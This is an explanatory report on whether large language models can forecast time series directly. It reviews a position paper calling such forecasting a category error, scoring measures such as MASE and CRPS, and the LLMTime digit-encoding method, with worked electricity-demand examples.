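# Large language models as direct forecasters of time series

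## The question and the terms it needs

Time series forecasting means predicting a quantity's later values from a record of its earlier ones. Power companies, shops, hospitals and central banks depend on it, and for most of its history forecasters have used statistical models fitted to numbers. In the 2020s researchers began using large language models (LLMs) for forecasting. These are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. An LLM can write digits as readily as words, so a user can paste in a column of figures and ask for the next ones. Researchers disagree about whether this is a sensible way to forecast, and about what else an LLM might usefully do.

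Suppose a grid operator needs a forecast of electricity demand for every hour of next week, and the weather service has announced a heatwave from Tuesday to Thursday. A numerical forecasting model receives the hourly readings of the past few weeks. From these it can pick up the morning rise, the evening peak and the quiet weekend, and continue them. It cannot use the announcement, because it has no input for text. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a heatwave to illustrate that the usual interfaces accept only past numbers and certain extra columns fixed in advance.

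An LLM can take a sentence about hot weather as input and give a sound explanation of why heat affects electricity demand, citing air conditioning, hot afternoons and nights that do not cool down. It is much less clear whether it can turn that explanation into 168 hourly demand values, with Wednesday afternoon at 46 gigawatts rather than 43.

(The example is a little unfair to the numerical model. If the operator has an hourly temperature forecast, and the model accepts one, most of what the announcement contains gets in without any LLM. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that an expensive LLM may only reproduce columns the numerical model already had. Text is worth the trouble where it carries something no column does, such as a steelworks closing for repairs or a public appeal to save power.)

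### What goes in and what comes out

A time series is a sequence of values in time order, $y_1, \dots, y_T$, usually at equal intervals. The horizon $H$ is the number of future steps to forecast, here 168. A history-only forecaster computes $\hat{y}_{T+1:T+H} = F(y_{1:T}, H)$ from the past values alone. A contextual forecaster computes $F(y_{1:T}, H, s)$, where the context $s$ is information beyond the past values, such as a description, a news item or a planned event. Liu and colleagues run one model both ways, which shows how much it gains from the context. A covariate is a second numerical series that the model receives alongside the one it forecasts, such as temperature for an electricity series.

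A point forecast gives one number for each future hour. A probabilistic forecast gives a distribution, either as quantiles (for example, the level that demand has a 90% chance of staying under) or as a set of sampled futures. The operator wants a probabilistic forecast, because how much spare capacity to hold depends on the bad cases. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) points out that quantiles for each hour don't specify how demand in one hour relates to demand in another, so they cannot give the chance that all three hot afternoons run high. The operator can estimate that chance from sampled futures.

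Before an LLM processes any text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are the units the model reads and writes. Chen and Wang show the word "Forecasting" split into "Fore", "cast" and "ing". Each token has an index number, and the model looks up a learned vector for that index. Language comes with pieces of roughly the right size. A series of real numbers does not, and designers have tried several ways of cutting one up:

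- They can write the values as text, so that the tokens are digits or clumps of digits.
- They can divide the range of values into bins and give each bin its own token. This is quantisation, and it costs precision: with bins half a gigawatt wide, 41.1 and 41.4 become the same token.
- They can group consecutive values into a patch and convert the whole patch into one vector, with no rounding into bins.

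Patches also save much computing. The attention mechanism in these networks compares each token with itself and every other token, so the number of comparisons is the square of the number of tokens. Two weeks of hourly demand is 336 tokens if each value is a token, which requires 112,896 comparisons. The same data is only 14 tokens if each patch covers 24 hours, which requires 196 comparisons.

A time series foundation model (TSFM) is a model pretrained on a large and varied collection of numerical series and then applied to new ones. Examples include Chronos-2, TimesFM and Moirai. The older practice was to estimate a separate model for each dataset, which works poorly when the series is short. A TSFM works zero-shot, meaning that it takes a new series as input and continues it without any change to the model's parameters. Some TSFMs borrow their architecture from language models, but this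 report distinguishes the two by their training data, and TSFMs are trained on numerical series.

A "zero-shot" model may already have been exposed to the data, which Chen and Wang treat as a separate issue. Leakage occurs when the values to be forecast, or facts that reveal them, have already reached the model. Xu and colleagues distinguish two routes. An input may contain information that was unavailable at the time of the forecast, such as the temperature later recorded instead of the one forecasters expected. Or the outcomes may be in the model's training data. If an LLM trained on last year's web pages is asked to "forecast" a week from the year before, its training data may include both the figures and newspaper reports about them.

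### Four places for a language model

Zhang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Time Series*, sort methods into five groups by the stage of the language pipeline each method changes. One of these groups passes the series through images such as charts. Xu and colleagues use three groups, for standalone LLMs, LLMs with tools, and LLMs paired with numerical models. For the present dispute, it is more useful to ask the narrower question of which component computes the final values. This distinguishes four places an LLM can occupy in a forecasting system.

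The operator can ask the LLM for the numbers directly. The prompt contains past demand as text, perhaps with the heatwave announcement above it, and the LLM's reply is the forecast. An LLM used this way is a direct LLM forecaster. The best-known example is LLMTime, a 2023 method. It puts spaces between digits so that each digit becomes its own token.

An LLM can also forecast without using text. A numerical encoder cuts the history into patches and converts each patch into a vector of the size the LLM expects. The LLM's pretrained layers transform these vectors, and a new output layer converts the result into 168 values. An LLM used this way is called a backbone. Developers usually freeze most or all of its weights and train the parts around it, hoping that layers trained on language will also be useful for other kinds of sequences.

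An LLM can also work on the inputs or output of a numerical model that makes the forecast. As an adviser, the LLM reads a heatwave announcement and produces a covariate, such as a column with a 1 for every heatwave hour and a 0 elsewhere. As an editor, it receives the finished forecast and raises the values for Wednesday afternoon by 8%. Xu and colleagues describe systems of both sorts, including one that converts news into sentiment scores for a small neural network and one in which an LLM uses business context to revise air-ticket sales forecasts. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) uses an LLM agent to turn a baseline prediction into a forecast that a business can act on. An adviser's covariate can leave out useful information, as the column of ones and zeros omits how hot the week will be and how sure the weather service is.

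Last, the LLM can act only as a controller. It reads the request, picks a TSFM, runs the code that fetches the data and checks that the output has 168 rows. It returns that output unchanged, so every value comes from the TSFM.

Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Universal Time Series Foundation Models Rest on a Category Error*, argue that LLMs should stay "outside the numerical loop", as orchestrators and not as predictors of raw numbers. The controller is clearly outside the loop, and the direct forecaster and the backbone are inside it. The adviser and the editor are harder to place. The adviser's heatwave flag describes the world, and the numerical model still determines how many gigawatts it changes the forecast by. The editor's 8% increase is itself a small numerical prediction. A strict reading puts the editor inside the loop and a lenient one does not, so a success for LLM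 editing could count for or against the argument.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast needs a baseline to be compared with, usually the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last full season. If the season is a week, the forecast for next Wednesday is last Wednesday's value. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, notes that the seasonal naive forecast is the best possible when each value equals the one a season earlier plus random noise. The forecaster has to choose the season. Hourly electricity demand has both a daily and a weekly cycle, and a forecast that repeats the previous day will wrongly predict Friday's demand for Saturday.

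Average errors are also hard to compare across series of different scales. An average error of 15 is excellent for a series around 2,000 and poor for one around 30. Dividing each error by the actual value gives a percentage, but the percentage becomes infinite when the actual value is zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, instead proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the forecast's average error by the average error of a naive forecast on the history. They used the plain naive forecast, which repeats the previous value, but benchmarks for TSFMs generally use the seasonal naive forecast.

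Suppose the operator splits each day into four six-hour blocks and has two days of history, which gives eight values in gigawatts. A model forecasts the third day, which turns out to be hot.

| Block | Day 1 | Day 2 | Seasonal naive, day 3 | Model, day 3 | Actual, day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 20 | 22 | 22 | 23 | 24 |
| Morning | 30 | 32 | 32 | 33 | 37 |
| Afternoon | 36 | 40 | 40 | 42 | 46 |
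| Evening | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 29 |

The scaling factor comes from the history alone. Repeating day 1 as a forecast of day 2 gives errors of 2, 2, 4 and 0, which average 2. On day 3 the model's errors are 1, 4, 4 and 3, which average 3, so its MASE is 3/2 = 1.5.

A MASE above 1 does not indicate failure here, because day 3 was harder to forecast than the history. The seasonal naive forecast has errors of 2, 5, 6 and 3 on the same day, which average 4 and give a MASE of 2.0. *Error measures*, another chapter of the same textbook, notes that forecasts several steps ahead are bound to look worse when scaled by one-step errors, and cites a study in which competitive methods had a MASE of 1.38 on monthly data and 2.28 on yearly data.

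For this reason benchmarks report a relative MASE, which is the model's MASE divided by the seasonal naive's MASE on the same task. The model above gets 1.5/2.0 = 0.75, so its error was a quarter smaller than the baseline's. Seasonal naive scores 1.0 by construction, and lower is better. The scaling factor cancels out of this ratio on a single series, but it matters when a task contains many series on different scales, because without it the series with the largest values would dominate the average.

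To get one figure for a whole benchmark, Liu and colleagues average the MASE within each of 78 groups of series, divide by the seasonal naive's average for the group, and take the geometric mean of the 78 ratios. If a model halves the baseline's error on one group and doubles it on another, the geometric mean of the two ratios is 1.0, while the ordinary average is 1.25. *t0* (2026), a paper on a new TSFM, describes the same normalisation for GIFT-Eval, the standard benchmark for such models, which has 97 tasks from 23 datasets. A relative MASE of 0.75 does not show how large the error is in gigawatts or whether the baseline was any good.

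MASE judges one number per step. For a probabilistic forecast the common measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). ECMWF's *A hydrologist's guide to the CRPS*, a 2025 memorandum from the European weather-forecasting centre, gives it in a form that needs only a set of $M$ sampled values $\hat{y}_j$ and the outcome $y$:

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}|\hat{y}_j - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}|\hat{y}_j - \hat{y}_k|$$

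The first term is the average distance from the samples to the outcome. The second subtracts half the average distance between the samples, which partly rewards a forecast for including uncertainty. On the hot afternoon, demand reached 46. A single forecast of 42 scores 4, its absolute error. Two samples at 42 and 48 lie on average 3 from the outcome and 3 from each other (counting each sample's zero distance from itself), so they score 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Spreading the samples too widely makes the score worse. Samples at 30 and 60 score 15 − 7.5 = 7.5. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution.

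CRPS computed separately for each time step does not measure how a forecast links values over time. ECMWF compares two ten-day forecasts of river flow that have the same set of values for each day but join them into different paths. Their daily scores are identical, but for total flow over the ten days one scores 127 cubic metres per second and the other 438.

### The claims at issue

The argument against direct LLM forecasting rests on three claims. One is that turning numbers into text tokens loses information. Experiments that write series out as digits are relevant to this claim. So are the time series foundation models (TSFMs) that round values into bins, because they also lose precision but were not trained on language.

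A forecaster can have contextual knowledge of a series without generative knowledge, or the reverse. Contextual knowledge concerns the circumstances that affect a series, such as the fact that heat raises demand. Generative knowledge is knowledge of the rule that produces a signal's next values from its earlier ones. Dai and colleagues accept that LLMs have contextual knowledge but deny that it amounts to generative knowledge. The most direct test of their claim uses series computed from known equations, because the experimenter has the rule and can compare the LLM's continuation with it. Tasks in which the text contains part of the answer test how well an LLM can forecast with contextual knowledge alone.

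The remaining claim, that the LLM therefore belongs outside the numerical loop, is practical and does not follow automatically from the other two. A forecaster that loses some precision but can use the announcement might still beat an exact one that cannot. Testing the claim requires comparing whole systems: LLM-backbone forecasters with and without the LLM, LLMs with and without reliable information about the coming week, and hybrids against the numerical models inside them.

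## The argument that direct numerical prediction is a category error

The 2026 position paper by Dai and colleagues mainly argues against the universal TSFM, a single model pretrained on share prices, heart traces, weather and server logs together. The "category error" of the title is the belief that such a model makes sense. LLMs that write out forecasts get only one paragraph, in a section of replies to opponents. The two arguments are separate, so universal TSFMs could be a bad idea even if LLMs are good forecasters, or vice versa. For both, Dai and colleagues rely on definitions, theorems and other researchers' results, and report no experiments of their own.

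### Containers and modalities

A category error is treating something as a kind of thing it is not. Dai and colleagues say that TSFM developers treat time series as a modality when it is only a container. In a modality, patterns have a shared meaning wherever they occur. Edges in pictures are produced by the same optics whether they outline a cat or a car, so a network that learns to detect edges in ordinary photographs can also use them in medical X-rays. A container is just a format. Any list of times and values is a time series, and a spike in a share price has no physical connection with a spike in a heart trace or in the vibration of a turbine. A series of readings that drops to zero and stays there means a loose sensor if it comes from an industrial battery, but a shop closed for the night if it records sales. A model that represents both records identically cannot distinguish the two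 events.

(Language is a less tidy contrast than they need. They mention that "apple" can be a fruit or a company, and readers tell which from the surrounding words. A flat line at zero has surroundings too. Sales that fall to zero every evening at eight do not look much like a battery voltage that held steady for a month.)

In the mathematical version of the argument, a record with $T$ time steps and $C$ channels is a point in a space of $d = T \times C$ dimensions. A symmetry is a transformation that preserves meaning, such as moving a cat to another part of a picture. The versions of a record that the symmetries can produce form its orbit. A learner that treats each orbit as a single object works in a smaller space, called the quotient. Dai and colleagues define a modality as data with a symmetry group that makes the quotient's dimension far smaller than $d$.

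A symmetry of all time series would have to preserve the rules of every domain $\mathcal{D}_k$ at once, so the universal group is the intersection of the domains' own groups:

$$G_{\text{univ}} = \bigcap_k \text{Stab}(\mathcal{D}_k)$$

Here $\text{Stab}(\mathcal{D}_k)$ is the set of transformations that turn valid series of domain $k$ into valid series of the same domain. Rescaling belongs to this set for financial returns but not for heart traces, where amplitude has medical meaning. Dai and colleagues conclude that such conflicts rule out every transformation except the identity, which changes nothing, so the quotient is the whole space. They derive from this that a learner needs at least on the order of $1/\epsilon^d$ examples in the worst case to reach error $\epsilon$ on a container. For an error of 0.1 on series of only 20 values, the bound is $10^{20}$ examples.

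### How much a symmetry saves

Dividing out a symmetry removes only as many dimensions as its orbits have. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, give the dimension of the quotient of a space $\mathcal{M}$ by a group $G$ as

$$\dim(\mathcal{M}) - \dim(G) + \min_x \dim(G_x)$$

where $G_x$ contains the transformations that leave the point $x$ where it is. A finite group removes no dimensions. It multiplies the effective number of examples by the size of the group, which is useful but is a different sort of gain.

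A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Horizontal and vertical slides form a two-dimensional group, so dividing them out leaves 150,526 dimensions, and dividing out rotation and zoom as well leaves 150,524. On a real pixel grid, the possible slides form a finite set, so dividing them out removes no dimensions. By the criterion of Dai and colleagues, then, images are a container as well. They refer to a "grammar group" for language but do not define one.

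Images are learnable mainly because photographs occupy a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of pixel values. Neighbouring pixels tend to match, and surfaces tend to continue. The paper's definition of a modality mentions such constraints, but its proof concerns only symmetry groups. Proving that time series share no exact symmetry does not rule out shared statistical regularities. Many series change little from one step to the next, repeat daily or weekly, or drift back to an average after a shock.

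The universal group is also probably not trivial. A heart trace should receive the same forecast in millivolts as in microvolts, apart from a factor of 1,000. The definition allows for this, since it includes functions whose output transforms along with their input. *DELPHYNE* (Ding, Mittal and Gopal, 2025) describes a TSFM for financial and general data that normalises each series separately before processing it. This removes two dimensions, level and scale, the same number that sliding removes from a picture.

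Dai and colleagues add a result from control theory that any sequence can be produced by some linear system, so no sequence is impossible. But a forecaster can still learn if some sequences are much more common than others. In *On foundation models for time series* (2026), a reply to the paper, Magnus Ross makes the related point that the tasks people care about may be a small subset of all conceivable tasks, and that one model may do well on that subset.

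The bound of $1/\epsilon^d$ fails for a similar reason. It describes the worst case, in which the function to learn may change almost arbitrarily from one point to the next. With $d$ at 150,526, it would rule out image recognition. Smoother functions require far fewer examples. In the setting of Tahmasebi and Jegelka, the excess error after $n$ examples shrinks like $n^{-s/(s+d/2)}$, where $s$ measures how many derivatives the function has. Their theorem requires $s > d/2$, so the number of examples grows no faster than $1/\epsilon^2$ at any dimension, although the constants also depend on the dimension. Nobody has shown that forecasting problems satisfy this strong smoothness assumption, but there is no more evidence that they are as irregular as the worst-case bound assumes.

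### Evidence on mixing domains

Experiments can test whether domains share enough to help each other. Dai and colleagues cite several as evidence of negative transfer, which occurs when training on one domain makes a model worse on another. But in one of the cited studies, *Intra-domain and cross-domain transfer learning for time series data* (2022), Otović, Njirjak and colleagues concluded that transfer was very likely either to help or to do no harm, even between unrelated domains. They trained four kinds of network on three sets of earthquake records and one set each of speech, muscle signals and share prices. They then retrained each network on 1,500 or 9,000 examples from every other dataset, and repeated the experiment seven times. *InstructTime++* (2026) reports that pretraining across domains improved time series classification, including on two datasets from domains absent from the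 pretraining. No model in either study forecast a new series without further training, so this is indirect evidence about zero-shot TSFMs.

Ding and colleagues provide better support for the position paper. They trained one network on artificial waves, another on artificial series with the bursts of volatility typical of financial markets, and a third on half of each. They measured log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability (or probability density) that a model gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. With 128 past values as input, the mixed network scored 0.114 on the financial series and −0.073 on the waves, while the networks trained on only one kind of series scored 0.087 and −0.102 respectively. The mixed network's smaller share of each kind of data may explain some of the difference. But with real data, adding financial series to the pretraining of their TSFM also raised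 its zero-shot error on electricity transformers. A little training on the transformer data then eliminated that increase.

*How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* also links zero-shot performance to the domains in the pretraining data. Ross describes a 2025 experiment by Zhang and co-authors in which training a small model (10 million parameters) on all the datasets together improved performance on about half of them but made it much worse on two, cloud computing and sales.

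Dai and colleagues also misreport a result on scale. They cite *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that larger TSFMs get worse on data unlike their training data. Yao and colleagues trained models with about a thousand to a hundred million parameters and found that error fell with size on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Log loss fell at similar rates on the two, and percentage error fell faster on the unfamiliar data. They also found that design changes in two published TSFMs mostly helped on familiar data and weakened the benefit of scale on unfamiliar data. That is a reason to be careful about architecture, but it doesn't show that larger TSFMs get worse on unfamiliar data.

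Mixing domains can therefore reduce accuracy, and how much depends on which domains are mixed and whether the model is retrained afterward. Dai and colleagues allow for much of this. They treat domains as more or less closely related and support "area-specific" large models, such as one for energy and traffic together. They have also become more cautious. The abstract of their first version, which they posted in February 2026, stated as fact that universal models degenerate into expensive "Generic Filters", which do little more than smooth the past. The later version presents this as an open hypothesis. *Time-Series Foundation Models Require Explicit Domain-Level Benchmarks*, another position paper, starts from the same diversity of domains but calls only for separate test scores in each.

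### One history with two futures

The domains would not need a common grammar if a universal model contained specialist sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sent each series to the right one. Dai and colleagues answer that the router has only the numbers, and incompatible processes can produce the same numbers. In their example, the history 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 might come from a share price with upward drift, or from a machine approaching a target of 10 by the rule $x_{t+1} = \alpha x_t + (1-\alpha) \cdot 10$.

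The machine cannot produce that history. To go from 1 to 2 it needs $2 = \alpha + 10(1-\alpha)$, which gives $\alpha = 8/9$. Each step then closes a ninth of the remaining distance to 10, so the increases shrink and the values are 1, 2, 2.89, 3.68 and 4.38. By the fifth value the two processes differ by 0.62, and a router could tell them apart unless the measurements are noisy.

A water tank repairs the example. Let it fill by one unit an hour until it is full at 5.

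| Hour | Steady rise | Approach to 10 | Tank that holds 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.89 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.68 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.38 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 5.01 | 5 |

The steady rise and the tank now have identical histories but different sixth values. If both are equally likely, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 5.5, which neither process produces. Dai and colleagues warn about this averaging, which comes from asking for a single number. A probabilistic forecast can put half its weight on 5 and half on 6. If the outcome is 6, this forecast has a CRPS of 0.25, against 0.5 for the single value 5.5. Dai and colleagues claim that CRPS, like squared error, favours smooth outputs, but in this example it does not.

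Two tanks of different sizes would cause the same ambiguity within a single domain, so a domain-specific model would face it too. A longer history would help if it included an earlier filling, and so would a sentence giving the tank's capacity.

The extra loss from using a good router is also limited. Suppose the router starts with equal weights on $K$ experts and updates them by Bayes' rule. The probability it gives to a whole series is the average of the experts' probabilities, which is at least $1/K$ times the right expert's. Its total log loss over the series can therefore exceed the right expert's by at most $\log K$. With seven experts, this limit is 1.95, or less than 0.006 per hour over two weeks of hourly data. Real networks may fall short of this, as the mixed network of Ding and colleagues probably did.

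### The error floor

The second main argument is that a forecaster with only the series' history has an error it can never remove if unobserved events from outside the series affect the outcome. Dai and colleagues call this the "Autoregressive Blindness Bound" and take it from *Intervention-Aware Forecasting* by Xu, Wang and Xu (2024), two of whom also co-wrote the position paper.

A general version takes a few lines. Let $h$ be the history, $y$ the value to forecast, and $m(h) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid h]$ the average of all the outcomes that could follow that history. For any forecast $f(h)$, write the error as $(y - m(h)) + (m(h) - f(h))$ and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because for a given history $y - m(h)$ averages to zero. This leaves

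$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - f(h))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(y \mid h)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(m(h) - f(h))^2\big]$$

A perfect history-only forecaster outputs $m(h)$, which makes the second term zero. The first term does not contain $f$, so it is a floor on the error that no model, however large, can lower.

Suppose a steelworks runs its furnaces on one day in ten, at random, and this adds 10 to the day's electricity demand. The rest of the demand can be predicted exactly from the history. The best forecast from history alone is then the demand without the furnaces plus 1. It is wrong by 1 on nine days out of ten and by 9 on the other, so its mean squared error is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 81 = 9$. An operator who also has the furnace calendar can reduce this error to zero.

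The floor also depends on how well the history predicts the furnace runs. If the works ran the furnace exactly every tenth day, the history would be enough to predict each run and the floor would again be zero. Suppose instead that the works draws extra power on one evening in five, that half of those evenings are followed by a furnace run the next day, and that runs never happen otherwise. The chance of a run is then 0.5 on a fifth of days and zero on the rest, so the floor is $0.2 \times 25 = 5$. Xu, Wang and Xu assume that outside events are independent of the history, which excludes such cases. Their formula for linear systems, $B \Sigma B^\top$, multiplies the variance of the event by the square of its effect, and gives $10^2 \times 0.09 = 9$ for the random furnaces. For other systems they replace $B$ with a gradient, and the result is in general only an approximation to the conditional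 variance.

Dai and colleagues present the floor as a consequence of the category error and as an explanation of why TSFMs fail when a series' behaviour changes. The steelworks example fits neither description. Every day has the same one-in-ten chance of a run, so the statistics never change. The floor of 9 also applies equally to a universal TSFM, an area-specific model and a linear regression if each has only the history.

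They anticipate the complaint that the bound is a tautology, and reply that it is valuable because it refutes the belief that a model with enough data can learn the distribution of all future interventions. But the best history-only forecaster in the example has learned that distribution perfectly, and lacks only the information about whether the furnaces will run tomorrow. For a shock with no precedent, the distribution can't be learned from the past, but that is a separate claim that the bound does not prove.

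The remedy is to supply the missing information, and a universal model can accept it. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) sets forecasters two tasks. The first provides the past of a series and its numerical drivers, and the second adds the drivers' future values. A TSFM that accepts covariates can attempt both. Xu, Wang and Xu supply text instead. In their simplest dataset, the frequency of a wave changes from time to time, with a sentence announcing each change, so the lowest possible error given the text is zero. Their forecaster, FIATS, converts the text into vectors and contains no LLM.

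This part of the argument, if anything, favours direct LLM forecasters. With only the digits, an LLM has the same lowest achievable error as any other method, but that error is lower if the LLM is also given the furnace calendar in words.

### The case against LLMs as forecasters

The paragraph on LLMs is a reply to an earlier position paper, *What Can Large Language Models Tell Us about Time Series Analysis*, by Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024). They proposed the LLM as the "central hub" of time series analysis, in any of three roles. As an enhancer, it supplies descriptions and outside knowledge to other models. As a predictor, it makes the forecast, either from a text prompt or with added trained layers. As an agent, it interacts with the user, reasons about the task and calls tools. For the predictor role, they hypothesized that LLMs excel at time series tasks and cited early results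 from LLMTime and from frozen LLM backbones.

Jin and colleagues' experiment tested classification. They gave GPT-3.5 forty recordings from phones that people wore at the waist, ten each of standing, sitting, lying and walking. It labelled every standing example correctly but consistently mistook lying for sitting or standing. When they asked why, it made up plausible reasons. When they asked for artificial data, it copied the examples and described the copies as continuing the trend. Forty recordings and a long-superseded model are weak evidence either way. Jin and colleagues acknowledged the gap between text and numerical data. One of their suggestions was to keep the knowledge of time series in external models and have the LLM choose among them and operate them.

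Dai and colleagues want that too, but they reject the predictor role on two grounds. The first is that aligning a chaotic or physical series with text tokens is "a mathematically lossy compression". Some loss is certain, but its size depends on how many digits the forecaster writes, and instruments such as electricity meters already round their readings.

The other ground is that an LLM's knowledge that a holiday raises sales is "contextual correlation, not intrinsic sequence generation". They say that LLMs cannot adequately learn causal or generative structure from observational data alone, but they cite CLadder, a 2023 test of causal reasoning in language models, which is not a forecasting study. The objection is also too broad, because it applies equally to exponential smoothing, which has no causal model of electricity demand, and to TSFMs, which also learn from observational data. For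 an ordinary week, a forecaster needs the distribution of what usually follows such a history, and correlations can provide it. Causal knowledge becomes necessary when someone changes the system in a new way, such as by introducing an unprecedented tariff.

### What context can add

Information theory gives the distinction between contextual and generative knowledge an exact form. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) proves that a forecaster's expected log loss is the sum of two quantities. One is the conditional entropy of the outcome, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who has the true distribution. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a penalty for the difference between the forecaster's distribution and the true one. For a forecaster $q$ with history $h$ and context $s$, this gives

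$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(y \mid h, s)] = H(y \mid h) - I(y; s \mid h) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)\big]$$

where $p$ is the true distribution of $y$ given both $h$ and $s$. The middle term is the conditional mutual information of future and context given the history:

$$I(y; s \mid h) = H(y \mid h) - H(y \mid h, s)$$

Text that only repeats what the history already shows, for instance that demand falls at weekends, cannot improve the expected log score of the best history-only forecast.

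In these terms, a forecaster has generative knowledge if its KL penalty is small when it has only the history. It has contextual knowledge if it can achieve the gain that $I(y; s \mid h)$ makes available. The formula cannot establish whether LLMs have generative knowledge.

In the steelworks example, suppose the rest of demand varies randomly around its expected level with a standard deviation of 1. The calendar removes the uncertainty about a one-in-ten event, which lowers expected log loss by $-0.1 \ln 0.1 - 0.9 \ln 0.9 \approx 0.325$ per day. A numerical model with the exact distribution but no calendar misses this gain. An LLM that uses the calendar gets the gain and the right expected level, but suppose its spread is twice as wide as it should be. With normal distributions, the KL penalty for the wide spread is $\ln 2 + 1/8 - 1/2 \approx 0.318$, so the LLM's log loss is lower by less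 than 0.01. Squared error ignores the stated spread, and on that measure the LLM is far better, with an expected error of 1 against the numerical model's 10. The choice of measure can therefore decide which of the two looks better.

More generally, a direct LLM forecaster with context beats a history-only numerical model on log loss if its KL penalty exceeds the other model's by less than $I(y; s \mid h)$. If the LLM instead summarizes the text for a numerical model, the summary $u$, perhaps a column of ones and zeros, cannot contain more information about the future than the text does, so $I(y; u \mid h) \le I(y; s \mid h)$. The practical dispute is whether summarizing the text hurts the forecast more than having the LLM compute the numbers itself, and the answer can differ from one task to the next.

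A poor forecaster may gain more from context than $I(y; s \mid h)$, because the text can also correct its mistakes about the history. If an LLM improves greatly when a prompt mentions that the data are hourly and repeat weekly, this may only mean that it had missed the weekly cycle. Contextual and generative knowledge are also hard to separate when the text contains the generating rule, such as the equation of a pendulum. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026), which uses $I(y; s \mid h)$ to measure the unique contribution of text, explains that it has no closed form when the variables are continuous and high-dimensional and their densities are unknown. Researchers therefore have to estimate it from a limited sample.

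### Perceiver, controller and solver

Dai and colleagues propose three components in place of a universal model. A perceiver turns outside information, such as a news report, into a formal signal. A controller uses the signal to determine which regime the system is in and whether to override the usual forecasting model. A solver then computes the forecast, given the signal. They argue that the controller is not just another universal model, because choosing between regimes is much simpler than generating a trajectory. That is plausible for the choice of regime, but the solver still has to estimate how large the effect is, and for a new kind of event it has no examples to learn from.

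They also want a new measure of success. Benchmarks should record how quickly a model recovers after a structural break, a lasting change in how the series behaves. If the break occurs at time $t_I$, $E(t)$ is the error at time $t$, and $E_{\text{baseline}}$ is the model's average error over a stable period beforehand, then the time-to-recovery is

$$\text{TTR} = \min\{k \ge 1 : E(t_I + k) \le E_{\text{baseline}}\}$$

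One lucky error is enough to satisfy this. Take two models with a baseline error of 2:

| Steps after the break | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of a model that adapts | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Error of a model that does not | 9 | 2 | 11 | 8 | 12 | 10 |

The model that adapts has a time-to-recovery of 5, while the other has one of 2 because the series happened to pass near its forecast at the second step. Averaging the error over several steps would mostly fix this. Each model is also measured against its own baseline, so a model that was inaccurate before the break has an easier target afterwards.

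In an appendix, Dai and colleagues concede that a volatile model may recover by chance. They suggest a second measure, intervention recall, the share of true breaks that a system flags within a short time. A system that raises an alarm at every step would score 100%, so this measure needs to be paired with a count of false alarms.

The appendix also sketches four ways to build the proposed system. In one, an LLM agent writes and runs statistical code and outputs the predictions. In another, a neural network feeds images or text into a numerical forecaster. In a third, an LLM guides the choice between small models trained on the spot and a larger one. In the fourth, a small controller, such as a Kalman filter (a standard method for correcting estimates as new measurements arrive), corrects the forecasts of a solver, which is a frozen TSFM "or an LLM". If the solver is an LLM, it produces the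 forecast itself and is therefore inside the numerical loop. This design's perceiver tracks only recent forecast errors, so it has no advance notice of a heatwave or a furnace run.

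## Writing numbers as text: LLMTime and its successors

LLMTime is the simplest direct LLM forecaster and the one that Dai and colleagues' objection fits best. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues introduced it in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023). They wrote each series as digits, gave the string to an ordinary LLM and used the continuation as the forecast. The method leaves the LLM's weights unchanged, and its basic version includes no description of the data.

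### From values to digits and back

The two days of electricity demand in the scoring example make a short test case. LLMTime first rescales each value $z$ to $x = (z - b)/a$. Here $b$ is the smallest value in the history or something a little lower, and $a$ is a chosen percentile of the shifted values. With $b$ at the minimum, 20, and $a$ at the median of the shifted values, 8, the series becomes:

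| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand (GW) | 20 | 30 | 36 | 26 | 22 | 32 | 40 | 26 |
| Rescaled | 0 | 1.25 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Written as | 0 | 1 2 5 | 2 0 0 | 7 5 | 2 5 | 1 5 0 | 2 5 0 | 7 5 |

Every value has two decimals, so the decimal point carries no information and LLMTime drops it. A comma after each value separates the time steps. The prompt for eight values has 27 tokens, made up of 19 digits and 8 commas.

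LLMTime puts spaces between digits because of how GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Gruver and colleagues mainly used, splits up numbers. Its tokeniser merges characters that often occur together, so it splits 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and changing one digit can shift all the splits. With spaces, each digit becomes its own token. Meta's LLaMA models already split numbers into digits, so the spaces only lengthened the prompt, and the forecasts got worse.

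LLMTime divides by a percentile instead of the maximum, so some values in the history have an extra digit. The prompt therefore contains examples of numbers gaining a digit, and the LLM can forecast values beyond the observed range. On the third day, demand reached 46, which LLMTime would write as 3 2 5, higher than any value in the prompt.

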